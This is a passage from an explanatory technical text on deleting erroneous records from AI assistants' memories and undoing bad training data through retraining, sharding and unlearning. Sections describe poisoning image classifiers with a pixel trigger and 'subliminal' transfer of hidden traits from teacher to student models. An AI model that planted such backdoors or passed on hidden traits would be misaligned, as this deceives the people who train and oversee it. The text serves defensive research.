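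Ohrimenko also measured how well an ordinary assistant follows a request to forget. She used invented facts about 100 people and a program that kept the whole conversation in the model's context. Two small OpenAI models correctly answered every question about the facts to be forgotten before the request, and 96 and 98.5 per cent of them afterwards. On a second set, about invented authors, one model's score rose from 89 to 95 per cent. Ohrimenko suggests this may be because a request to forget a fact repeats it, which places it closer to the next question.

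Her own system, DeLLM, keeps the messages in a database and gives the model at most five relevant ones for each reply. It logs which messages it supplied, and when the user deletes one, it uses the log to delete everything in Dep(m). It does not store the deletion request with the other messages, because a later search could then retrieve the fact from it. With DeLLM, correct answers about the deleted facts fell from 100 to 2.5 per cent, close to the 1 to 1.7 per cent that a model with no memory scored by guessing. Answers about the other facts were unaffected.

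She compared this with deleting every message whose wording was similar enough to the request. To remove as much as DeLLM did, the similarity search had to delete so many unrelated messages that the score on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100 to 25.8 per cent. DeLLM can also make answers less accurate, because five messages sometimes leave out what the model needs. On a test of recall from long conversations, one model scored 79 per cent with DeLLM and 84 per cent with the whole conversation available.

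### Comparing with an agent that never saw the record

*AfterDeleteBench* rules out lucky guesses by running two copies of each agent. One receives a message containing an invented secret code, saves a summary of its records and then deletes the message. The other goes through the same steps with a neutral message instead. Only the first copy ever saw the code, so any difference between their answers comes from having seen it.

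The researchers asked each agent for the code once. The exposed agents gave the exact code in 68 per cent of 200 cases, and in 64 per cent of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. Agents that had never seen the code did not give it in any case. Neither did agents that saved no summary, which shows that the code survived in the summary.

The summary in this experiment was the text of the records joined together. In 150 of the first 200 cases, the records stated the code in full, and the exposed agents gave it in 136 of them. In the other 50, the parts of the code were in separate records and no agent put them together, which accounts for most of the 64 failures. A failure also does not prove that the code was gone, because the strict scoring could reject a reply for its format even if it contained the code.

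In a second experiment, the researchers split every code into a region, a word and a number and stored these in three separate labelled records, this time with a general rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Without the number, no model produced the full code, but the models still gave the region and the word in about two thirds of cases or more. The ordering note in the Harlow example could return in a similar way. If the memory still records that Thursday is the last delivery day before the weekend and that delivery takes two days, the assistant can work out "order by Tuesday" again after someone deletes the note. Raeesi and Roed's audit found the same effect with neighbouring database entries.

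In these tests, the software used the provenance log to delete every summary that had used the deleted message, then rebuilt each summary from the other records, if there were any. Recovery fell to zero in every setting where it had been positive. This result depended on a complete log, which was available because the benchmark's own software created the summaries and recorded every source. A real assistant may have copies that no log lists.

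An agent that gives a wrong answer can also save it to memory again. Of the 76 exposed agents that had recovered the code, 64 gave it again in a new session when the software did not save their answer, and all 76 did when it did. Two other models showed smaller or mixed effects. A filter that blocked the exact code from being saved prevented new copies but left the existing summary unchanged. Someone cleaning a live memory should therefore stop the agent from writing to it until the deletion is complete.

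### What deletion by lineage costs

Ameur and colleagues ran a harsher test of deletion. They inserted 71 secrets, such as a door code, into ten long conversations and had a language model with 7 billion weights write the memory. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and simulated an attacker who had every file and all the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets.

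Part of that figure matters more for privacy than for an assistant's behaviour, because a deleted row can stay in the unused space of a database file, where the assistant will not read it unless someone restores it. The researchers made these leftovers unreadable by encrypting each record under its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages. The attacker still recovered 67 secrets, all from memories that the model had written. For 60 of them, the exact secret was in a derived record that the assistant could retrieve and repeat.

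Their system, LinEra, makes the key of each derived record depend on the keys of all the records in the context it was written from:

key(d) = H(key(p₁), …, key(pₘ), r).

Here p₁ to pₘ are those records, r is a value belonging to d alone, and H is a function whose output nobody can compute without all of its inputs. LinEra deletes a message by making its key impossible to compute. Nobody can then compute the key of anything derived from it, so all the descendants become unreadable together, including copies in old backups. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

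This depends on counting everything in the context as a source. The researchers also tried a narrower rule, which recorded only the three entries most similar to each new memory as its sources. Deletion then destroyed far less, but the topics of 13 secrets survived in memories that the rule had not linked to the deleted messages.

The price of the full rule is that correct memories disappear as well. Suppose that a memory depends on f turns and that the operator deletes a random share p of all turns. Each of the f turns survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if every one of them does. Its chance of survival is therefore

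(1 − p)^f.

If p is 1 per cent, a memory that depends on 4 turns survives with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so about 4 per cent of such memories are lost. A memory that depends on 130 turns survives with probability 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.271, so about 73 per cent are lost.

The measurements come close to this. When the model wrote its memories from four turns at a time, each memory depended on 3.8 turns on average, and deleting 1 per cent of turns destroyed 3.8 per cent of the memories. When it summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in its context, each memory depended on 181.5 turns on average, and the same deletion destroyed 73.0 per cent. Applying the law to each memory's own f and averaging the results predicts 77.2 per cent. Applying it to the average of 181.5 gives 84 per cent, which is too high because memories with few sources survive much more often than the rest.

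The law also assumes that the deleted turns are chosen at random. This assumption fails when the errors all come from one bad document. In that case, the loss depends on how often the model later read that document or a summary of it.

Designers can therefore make a memory easier to correct by keeping the contexts small. This did not make the answers worse in these experiments. On questions about the conversations, memories written from four turns had an F1 score of 31.8, compared with 27.8 for the session summaries. (F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100.) By default, mem0 shows the model the last ten messages each time, which makes the contexts larger. In a trial with 60 messages, some containing secrets, only 3 of 130 memories survived deletion by the full rule.

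### Rebuilding from what remains

Much of what deletion removes can be written again. After deleting the summary of Monday, the assistant can summarise Monday's other messages, which restores the time of the budget meeting without the claim about Harlow. Ohrimenko proposes the same for summaries in DeLLM, since the log lists the remaining sources.

Ameur and colleagues measured how much this restores. Deleting 1 per cent of turns lowered the score of the session summaries from 27.8 to 13.8. The model then rewrote the 169 affected sessions in 19 minutes, which brought the score back to 27.9. The score of the memories written from four turns fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting 57 short passages restored them completely.

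The order of the repairs matters because the assistant wrote the ordering note from the summary. If it rewrites the note first, it will read the old summary and repeat the mistake. MemoRepair (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first withdrawing every record derived from the bad one, so the agent cannot use them during the repair. It then rebuilds records from sources that are still valid, starting with the records that others depend on. A rebuilt record goes back into use only if it passes a check and all the affected records it was built from have also been repaired.

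Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth, so MemoRepair gives each record i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ. It chooses the set of records that maximises

Σ(wᵢ − λcᵢ),

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. The set must include every affected record that its members need. Suppose the summary has a net worth of −2, because it is expensive to rewrite and nobody reads it, and the ordering note has a net worth of +5. The note needs the summary, and together they are worth +3, so MemoRepair rebuilds both. If the note were worth only +1, it would rebuild neither.

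MemoRepair also handles corrections, where someone replaces the false record with a true one. Far more can be rebuilt after a correction than after a plain deletion. In a collection of agents' records of using software tools, MemoRepair returned to use 45.1 per cent of the candidates for repair after a correction but 22.4 per cent after a plain deletion. In a second collection, from agents working on long tasks, the figures were 33.1 and 5.1 per cent, and many derived records there could not be computed without the deleted source. Similarly, the assistant cannot rewrite the ordering note if the manager only deletes her claim, because it no longer knows whether Harlow delivers on Fridays and so cannot work out the last day to order. If she adds that Harlow does deliver on Fridays, it can write "order by Wednesday". An operator who knows the true value should therefore supply it as part of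 the deletion.

Zhao and colleagues ran six existing memory systems on the same events. These left between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected records available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none. MemoRepair withdraws every record that the log connects to the error, and the researchers assumed a complete log, so the zero follows from the design and does not measure how complete such logs are in practice. The six systems' weak results are consistent with *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works which found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving what agents store than on recovering from errors in it or giving it up.

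### When a conclusion has a second justification

Deleting everything the model wrote with an error in its context also deletes conclusions that are true for some other reason. Suppose the assistant has saved the rule "schedule no paper deliveries for Friday". One justification is that Harlow doesn't deliver on Fridays, and a separate one is an email from the building manager saying the loading bay is closed that day. The first claim is false, but if the email is right, the rule should stay.

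Artificial intelligence researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In the late 1970s Jon Doyle developed the *truth maintenance system*, a program that records the justifications for each belief in a reasoning system. A justification is a set of other beliefs that together are enough to support the belief. The program keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and withdraws it when none does.

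In the example, removing the claim about Harlow correctly leaves the rule in place. The manager may see that the assistant still refuses Friday deliveries and conclude that the deletion failed. To tell whether it worked, she also has to check why the rule is still there.

Suppose the email was also wrong, because the bay closes on Sundays. The assistant goes on refusing Friday deliveries, even though the first deletion worked, until someone finds and removes this second error. The rule then has no justification left, and the system withdraws it. The discovery rate therefore matters even for a single conclusion, because an error with two sources remains active until the operator has found both.

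The two justifications must also be independent. Suppose there was no email, and the assistant had noted that the bay needs no staff on Fridays because no paper arrives then. It might later read that note as a reason not to schedule Friday deliveries. The rule and the note would support each other, and a system that checked only whether each had some justification would keep both after the claim about Harlow was deleted. A truth maintenance system therefore has to check that a belief's support does not depend on the belief itself.

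The same problem arises in databases that store the results of applying rules to their tables. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, gave two methods for keeping such results up to date. The simpler one stores a count of the ways each result can be derived, but not the derivations themselves. The delivery rule has a count of 2 because it can be derived from either the claim or the email. Deleting the claim lowers the count to 1. Deleting the email then lowers it to 0, and the database deletes the rule.

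Counting fails when results support each other in a circle. Without the email, the rule has one derivation from the claim about Harlow and one from the staffing note, and the note has one from the rule. When the claim is deleted, the rule's count falls from 2 to 1 and the note's stays at 1. Neither count reaches zero, so both results are kept even though nothing outside the circle supports them. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017) explain in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* that counting works only for rules without this kind of recursion.

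The second method, *delete-and-rederive*, does handle circles:

1. Delete the false record and everything that depends on it, even results that have other support.
2. Restore each deleted result that can be derived from the records that remain.
3. Work out what follows from the restored results, and repeat until nothing new appears.

In the circular case, the first step deletes both the rule and the note, and nothing that remains can restore either. In the email case, the first step deletes the rule, and the second restores it from the email. The second step can be slow. Hu and colleagues give an example in which computing the original results takes a number of steps proportional to n, the size of the data, but looking for other derivations after a deletion takes a number proportional to n². They combine the two methods, using counts to avoid much of the search.

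MemoRepair and LinEra's rebuilding follow the same plan of deleting widely and then restoring. They need it more than a database does, because a database rule states which records are enough for a conclusion, while the log of a model's context lists only what the model read. If the assistant had both the claim about Harlow and the email in view when it wrote the delivery rule, the log can't show that the email alone would have been enough. Deleting either source therefore deletes the delivery rule, which is why a memory's chance of surviving falls with every extra turn in the context. Asking the model to write the memory again tests whether the remaining sources support it.

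A database that applies the same rules to the same records always gets the same results, but a language model's output also depends on its weights. Ameur and colleagues prove that deletion by their full rule removes every influence of a source on the stored memory, provided that no other source repeats the information. They say that no storage scheme can remove certain things, including what the model's weights already hold.

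Conversations do not normally change the model's weights while they take place. MemoRepair also repairs skills stored in an agent's trained weights, but it does so by adjusting the weights, not by deleting records. If someone has trained the assistant's model on the wrong record, deleting that record and all its descendants leaves the weights unchanged, just as deleting the bad row left the slope of the fitted line unchanged. The model may then write the error into a rebuilt summary, and the log for that summary will list only correct sources.

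## Retraining without the erroneous data

To retrain, the operator discards the old model, sets new weights at random and runs the whole training procedure again on the retain set. The new model then doesn't depend on a deleted record, unless the retain set includes data that repeats that record or was derived from it. The retain set often does include such data, and the new model then learns the error again.

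Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) why retraining is the usual standard. Nobody can tell from a network's weights which data it learned from, because chance affects every training run and runs on different data can end with the same weights. Evidence that a record has no influence therefore has to come from how the network was trained, and retraining without the record provides it. Continuing to train the old model on the retain set doesn't provide that evidence, because the model starts from weights that the bad records helped to set.

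The drawback of full retraining is the computing time it takes. According to Hutson, Whitney and Conrad in *Forget Me Not?*, first training a language model with a few billion weights can take hundreds of thousands of graphics-processor hours. Full retraining repeats that work each time someone finds another error. Methods that adjust the old weights instead need less computation, but a developer can also reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for it.

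### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) for this purpose. The developer divides the data at random into parts called *shards* and trains a separate model on each, without exchanging information between the models. Every model makes a prediction for each query, and the most common prediction becomes the answer. A record can affect only the model trained on its own shard, so after a deletion the developer retrains only that model.

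Suppose a company has N = 1,000,000 training records in S = 20 shards of 50,000. Bourtoule and colleagues found that training time is proportional to the number of records, so one bad record requires about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. If staff find K bad records in random places and remove them together, a given shard contains none of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of records to retrain on is therefore

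N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

| Bad records found | Records to retrain on, 20 shards | Records to retrain on, no shards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,999 | 999,999 | 20 times less work |
| 10 | about 401,000 | 999,990 | 2.5 times less work |
| 60 | about 954,000 | 999,940 | almost none |

With 60 scattered errors, nearly every shard contains at least one. This agrees with the paper's finding that SISA saves time only while the number of deletions is less than about three times the number of shards. But errors often have a common source, such as one faulty sensor. If the company had kept that sensor's records in a single shard, it could remove all 60 errors by retraining one model. Bourtoule and colleagues propose a similar grouping for users who are likely to request deletion.

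The developer can also divide each shard into slices, add them to the training data one at a time, and save the weights before adding each one. With five slices of 10,000 records each, the model trains on 10,000 records, then on 20,000, and so on up to 50,000. If training on 10,000 records is one unit of work, this takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. If the bad record is in the last slice, the developer reloads the weights saved before that slice was added and repeats only the last 5 units. If it is in the first slice, the developer repeats all 15. The average over the five positions is 11 units, about a quarter less than 15, and even a very large number of slices reduces the work by no more than a third on average.

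Bourtoule and colleagues measured the combined effect with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting again after 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster after 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, retraining was only 1.36 times faster after 39 deletions. The share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each shard held too few examples of each class.

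Starting each shard's model from one already trained on ImageNet reduced this loss. With ten shards of CIFAR-100, a smaller collection of images, the loss was under 1 point. However, any error in the data used to train the shared starting model would affect every shard's model, and retraining one of them would not remove it.

*IDSISA* (2026) tries to recover the lost accuracy by letting some shards' models teach others. As the paper points out, a model that teaches another may pass on the influence of data that someone later deletes, a problem that does not arise in SISA.

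A developer has to set up shards before training. If a model was trained without them, its operator may still have a copy of the weights saved before the first bad record was used, and can resume training from it.

### Bad records that nobody found

All of this assumes that the operator knows which records are bad. Suppose the table behind the fitted line contains the mistyped row (4, 20) twice. The slope is then

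w = (2 + 8 + 18 + 80 + 80) / (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 16) = 188 / 46 = 4.09.

If someone finds and deletes one of the two copies of the erroneous row, then refits the line, the slope becomes 108 / 30 = 3.6. The sound rows alone give a slope of 2. Deleting half of the erroneous rows therefore removes less than a quarter of the error in the slope.

The refitted line is the retrained reference for this deletion, but it is still wrong. An unlearned model with a slope of 3.6 would pass a test that compares it with this reference, so an operator correcting errors also has to check the model's answers against the truth.

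Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave this problem its name and tested it on image classifiers with two kinds of bad data:

- **Poisoning.** They turned 0.3 per cent of an image's pixels white, in the bottom right corner, and changed its label to class zero. A model trained on such images learns to put any image with the white patch in class zero.
- **Interclass confusion.** They took half the images in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave them the other class's label.

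In most tests they altered 1 per cent of the training data, though they had to alter 10 per cent for confusing cats and dogs to have a clear effect. They varied the discovery rate from 10 to 100 per cent and measured how often the corrected model gave the right label to new images of the affected kind.

Retraining from scratch brought no improvement against the poison when less than 80 per cent of the poisoned images had been found, and Goel and colleagues conclude that even 80 per cent was not enough. When 400 of the 500 poisoned images were found, the remaining 100, or 0.2 per cent of the training data, were enough for the model to learn the same response again. Retraining helped steadily more against interclass confusion as more of the erroneous data was found.

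*Selective Synaptic Dampening* (SSD), which needs less computation, did better against the poison. It estimates how much each weight matters for the forget set and for the retain set, and shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the forget set. SSD removed the effect of the poison with only 10 per cent of the poisoned images identified. However, it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 points in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and 3.3 points in CIFAR-100.

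SSD failed completely on interclass confusion. Goel and colleagues suggest that the poison depends on a few weights, whereas the confusion is spread over many. For the poison, some weights were about 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retain set, but for the confusion no ratio reached 200, so SSD had no small group of weights to shrink.

An operator rarely knows the discovery rate but can estimate it with a random audit. If staff carefully check a random tenth of the records and find 50 bad ones, the whole set probably contains about 500, and the discovery rate is about 10 per cent. The bad records found this way are also representative of all the bad records, as Goel and colleagues assume in all their tests, whereas those found through complaints may not be.

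### How regular the errors are

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) consider both the discovery rate and the *regularity* of the bad data, meaning how much the bad records resemble one another. Random mislabelling has low regularity. Each wrong label teaches the model something about one image, so an undiscovered error does little harm to its predictions for other images. A poison trigger has high regularity, and a few examples are enough to teach the model a pattern that it applies to every image with the trigger. Interclass confusion lies between the two. When some errors remain undiscovered, retraining is therefore least effective against the most regular ones.

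One typing error missed among a million records may not matter much, but a handful of missed records that share the same error, such as measurements from a batch converted with the wrong factor, can stop retraining from correcting the model.

Schoepf and colleagues' method, REM, first adds new neurons to the trained network. It then removes the known errors from the original neurons, which also damages the model's general accuracy. Next it trains the enlarged network on all the data, including the bad records, and sends every known bad record along the same path through the new neurons. That path learns the error, and undiscovered records of the same kind tend to strengthen the error there instead of in the original neurons. Finally, REM discards the new neurons.

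The tests of REM used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 corrupted images. On average across ten discovery rates and the three kinds of error, the uncorrected model correctly labelled 35.3 per cent of the corrupted images, a retrained model 53.6 per cent and a model adjusted with REM 81.2 per cent. On clean images, the retrained and adjusted models both scored about 90.5 per cent. When the discovery rate is low, an adjusted model can thus label corrupted images more accurately than a retrained one.

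Later methods can work when the operator no longer has all the original data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, which works without the bad records if the developer saved a summary of the final training step. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected images when 10 per cent of them had been identified, although another method that needed much more computation did better on CIFAR-100. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) needs neither the original training data nor the forget set, only a small sample of similarly corrupted records. These corrective tests used image models, so they don't show how many bad documents an operator must find to correct a language model.

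### Searching for the missing records

An operator can find more bad records by tracing the wrong behaviour back to the training data. An *influence estimate* measures how much a model's output would change if training had left out a particular record. For a small model, an operator can compute this exactly by leaving out each row in turn and refitting. For the line with two bad rows, whose slope is 4.09, the results are as follows.

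| Row left out | New slope | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4.13 | +0.05 |
| (2, 4) | 4.29 | +0.20 |
| (3, 6) | 4.59 | +0.51 |
| One copy of (4, 20) | 3.60 | −0.49 |
| Both copies of (4, 20) | 2.00 | −2.09 |

The search works here because only the bad rows lower the slope when left out. But leaving out a sound row, (3, 6), changes the slope more than leaving out any other single row, so an operator who ranked rows only by the size of the change would suspect the wrong one. The operator has to know which way the slope should move, and so must already know something about the correct answer.

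Each of the two copies also masks the effect of removing the other. Leaving out one lowers the slope by 0.49, and leaving out both lowers it by 2.09, more than twice the sum of the separate changes. When there are many similar bad records, removing just one can have almost no effect. In Goel and colleagues' poisoning test, removing even most of the 500 images changed nothing, so leaving them out one at a time would have revealed very little.

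Retraining a large model once for every record is impossible, so influence estimates use derivatives to predict the result. For the fitted line, the predicted change from leaving out a row (x, y) is

−x(y − wx) / Σx².

For one copy of (4, 20), this gives −4 × (20 − 16.35) / 46 = −0.32, where refitting gives −0.49. The estimate has the right sign but is a third too small, because it leaves out the change in the denominator's sum when the row is removed. In a neural network, the calculation needs second derivatives with respect to the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues say that it takes a lot of computation and that it is not obvious how to adapt it to show one record's effect on the weights of a complex network. Hutson and colleagues cite a similar judgement that the size of today's largest models makes it very difficult to determine what any single example did.

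An operator can also search for records that resemble the known bad ones. Goel and colleagues say that success depends on how many bad records the operator knows, how many numbers describe each record and how hard the error is to detect. The search is easy when staff know of many errors that share an obvious feature, such as a supplier's name. Results in learning theory suggest that the search may be impossible when staff know of few errors, many numbers describe each record and the error is subtle. In Goel and colleagues' poisoning test, the operator would have had at most 500 examples, each described by 3,072 numbers.

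In both kinds of search, a high score therefore gives staff a reason to check a record, but a low score is weak evidence that the record is sound, particularly if it may have near-duplicates.

### When the remaining data imply the error

Retraining can also fail to remove an error even when no remaining record states it. Suppose a price list wrongly gives the price of a part as £40, and the company deletes the list before retraining its model. The training data still include invoices that staff calculated from the list, charging £120 for three parts and £200 for five. None of the invoices mentions a unit price, but dividing either total by the number of parts gives £40.

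*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make such inferences from their training data. In five tasks from different fields, the researchers further trained models on examples that each gave indirect evidence about a hidden fact or rule. The models could then state the hidden information directly and use it in new kinds of task, without writing out reasoning first. In some cases, the trained models succeeded where a model given the same examples in its prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, so the problem may grow as models improve.

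*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain new examples. It also describes previous work in which models absorbed more from sources that other training data showed to be reliable. An error from a usually accurate source may therefore be harder to counter than the same error from an unreliable one.

Searching for the text of the false statement will not find records that were calculated from it. The operator has to find out what people or programs calculated from the error, as with the derived records in an assistant's memory, and correct or remove those results too. As well as dealing with the price list, the company should recalculate the figures in the invoices or leave them out of training. Testers can check for missed records by asking the retrained model directly for the unit price, since it may state a number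 that appears nowhere in its data.

### Data written by the old model

Companies often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. If an earlier model had learned an error, its outputs may repeat the error explicitly, and a search can find those copies. The outputs may also pass on a trait without mentioning it.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

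1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was, using 50 different wordings.

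Before training, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The rate reached 50.4 per cent when training and testing both used the model's default system prompt, and 97.9 per cent when both used one that called the model ChatGPT. The effect largely disappeared when the training and testing prompts differed. The model that had scored 50.4 per cent mentioned wolves in 12.9 per cent of answers when tested with an empty system prompt.

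Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through three chains of models, each ten generations long. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers that the previous generation had written. The first teachers, trained on text about owls, mentioned owls in every answer. Students mentioned them in 55.6 per cent of answers in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical.

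When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the network still showed a shift toward the teachers' preference on every question. Someone who tested only without the system prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone.

### When subliminal learning occurs

The effect depends strongly on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of further training that keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to them:

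W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. The preference transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer when the researchers trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins never transferred.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer was typically absent in that setting but strong with LoRA or with penalties that limit how much a model changes. Training all the weights therefore seems to lower the risk without ruling it out.

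The result also depends on how the two models are related. Tang and colleagues found that when teacher and student were the same small model, the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison model in 97 per cent of runs, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two had started from different random weights and seen their data in a different order, this happened in 19 per cent of runs, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

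The riskiest repair is therefore to retrain the same base model with LoRA on data that the faulty version wrote. A model retrained from new random weights should be much safer, though in all these experiments the student had already been trained on ordinary text before it was trained on the teacher's data. The experiments also mostly concern preferences for animals, and do not show that a particular false fact, such as a wrong price, would pass from teacher to student through unrelated numbers.

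Checking the data one record at a time may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, each drawn independently at the same overall frequencies. These sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in one family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. Where frequencies carry the preference, it is spread across the whole collection, and no single sequence looks wrong. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the same concern about cleaned records of agents' work, since each record could pass inspection while the full set still carried a signal.

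Testing only for the original trait can also miss a change. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

A more direct remedy is to log which model version wrote each record. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) applies this idea to networks of agents that learn from their own activity, where a version trained on the forget set collects new data that shape later versions. The paper's system replays its log to estimate how far the influence has spread, then cleans both the model and the riskiest remaining records. An operator with such a log can add everything the faulty version wrote to the forget set, retrain, and have the corrected model write replacements. Without a log, the operator can use the date the faulty version came into use as a rough cut-off.

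### Filtering before training

Removing a bad record before training takes far less work than removing its effect afterwards, because no weights depend on it yet. Hutson and colleagues recommend that companies audit their datasets and document where each part came from. Goel and colleagues list techniques for detecting mislabelled, biased and poisoned data. Developers can use these before the first training as well as after a problem appears.

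Filtering data before training can miss the same errors as searching for them later. A filter that looks for a false statement will pass invoices that only imply it, and one that checks records individually will pass numbers whose overall frequencies carry a trait. Filters can also discard sound records. A developer who filters should therefore still prepare for retraining by grouping records by source, saving the weights at intervals and recording which data a model wrote. The rejected records are worth keeping under separate control, because staff can use them as examples of known errors when searching for more.

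### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete trained models as well as the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built with improperly obtained user photos. A 2022 settlement with Kurbo, a weight-management company, required it to destroy models trained on children's personal data. Both cases concerned unlawful use of data, not false data. Hutson and colleagues report the objection that deleting a whole model over a tiny fraction of its data can be disproportionate, and suggest matching the remedy to the harm. They add that data protection authorities in the European Union can order the deletion of unlawfully processed personal data and restrict the use of models derived from it. They also argue that a deletion order should cover copies of the model and any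 models trained on its outputs, since deleting the original weights leaves those unchanged.

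## Adjusting a trained model to undo erroneous training data

When retraining is impractical, an operator can adjust the trained model's weights instead. The aim is to get close to the model that retraining without the erroneous data would produce, using much less computation. The usual methods differ in which records they use and in whether the operator can tell when to stop.

Most of them build on ordinary training, which lowers a *loss*, a number that measures the model's error on its data. For the line fitted earlier to four points, take half the sum of the squared errors, L(w) = ½Σ(y − wx)². The *gradient* ∇L is the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. A training step moves every weight a short way against its gradient:

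w ← w − η∇L(w),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

### Three corrections to the fitted line

The bad row (4, 20) pulled the slope up to 3.6, while the retrained reference has a slope of 2. *Further training on the retain set* takes ordinary steps using only the three sound rows:

w ← w − η∇L_R(w), where ∇L_R(w) = 14w − 28 = 14(w − 2).

At w = 3.6 the gradient is 22.4, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the first step subtracts 0.224 from w. Each step removes 14 per cent of the remaining distance to the reference value of 2. After five steps w is 2.75, and after 34 it is within 0.01 of the reference.

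*Gradient ascent on the forget set* needs only the bad records. It reverses training on them by raising their loss:

w ← w + η∇L_F(w), where ∇L_F(w) = 16w − 80 = 16(w − 5).

A slope of 5 would fit the bad row exactly, and ascent pushes the slope away from 5. At w = 3.6 the bad row's gradient is −22.4, equal and opposite to the retain set's, because the original fit ended where the two cancelled out. Both methods therefore take the same first step, but their later steps differ.

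| Steps at rate 0.01 | Further training on the retain set | Gradient ascent on the bad row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 2.65 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 2.35 | −1.18 |
| 20 | 2.08 | −22.2 |

Ascent moves the slope past 2 at the sixth step and speeds up, because the gradient grows as the slope gets further from 5. Stopping after five steps would leave a slope of 2.06, which is closer to 2 than further training gets in the same time. But the operator can't tell from the bad row alone when to stop. The right point is where the error on that row reaches 12, the same as the reference's error, and finding that number requires the reference.

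The third method, a *second-derivative correction*, divides the gradient by H_R, the rate at which the gradient itself changes:

w ← w − ∇L_R(w) / H_R.

For the sound rows H_R is 14, so the step subtracts 22.4 / 14 = 1.6 and reaches a slope of 2 at once. Since the two gradients are equal and opposite at the start, the operator can also use the bad row's gradient with its sign reversed, and then needs only H_R from the retain set. H_R has to be calculated from the sound rows alone, because dividing by the second derivative for all four rows, which is 30, gives a slope of 2.85. The influence estimate for the line with two bad rows fell short for the same reason.

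One step is enough because the loss of a fitted line is an exact parabola. The loss of a neural network is not, and its second derivative has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, use an approximation G that measures how much a change in the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Their step is

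θ ← θ + η(G + λI)⁻¹∇L_F(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, I is the identity matrix and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. A single step gave better results than earlier methods on ToFU, a test in which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. The operator can also save the update and apply it again if later training weakens its effect. McKinney and colleagues give no guarantee for neural networks, and their main aim is to make certain outputs less likely, which on its own is suppression. Neither of their two benchmarks involves poisoned data.

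### Restraining gradient ascent

A common way to limit the damage from ascent is to combine it with further training on the retain set:

w ← w − η(∇L_R(w) − c∇L_F(w)),

where c sets how heavily the forget set counts. This can stop the slope from running away, but it changes where the slope settles. With c = 0.1 it settles at 1.61 instead of 2, and with c = 0.875 or more it never settles.

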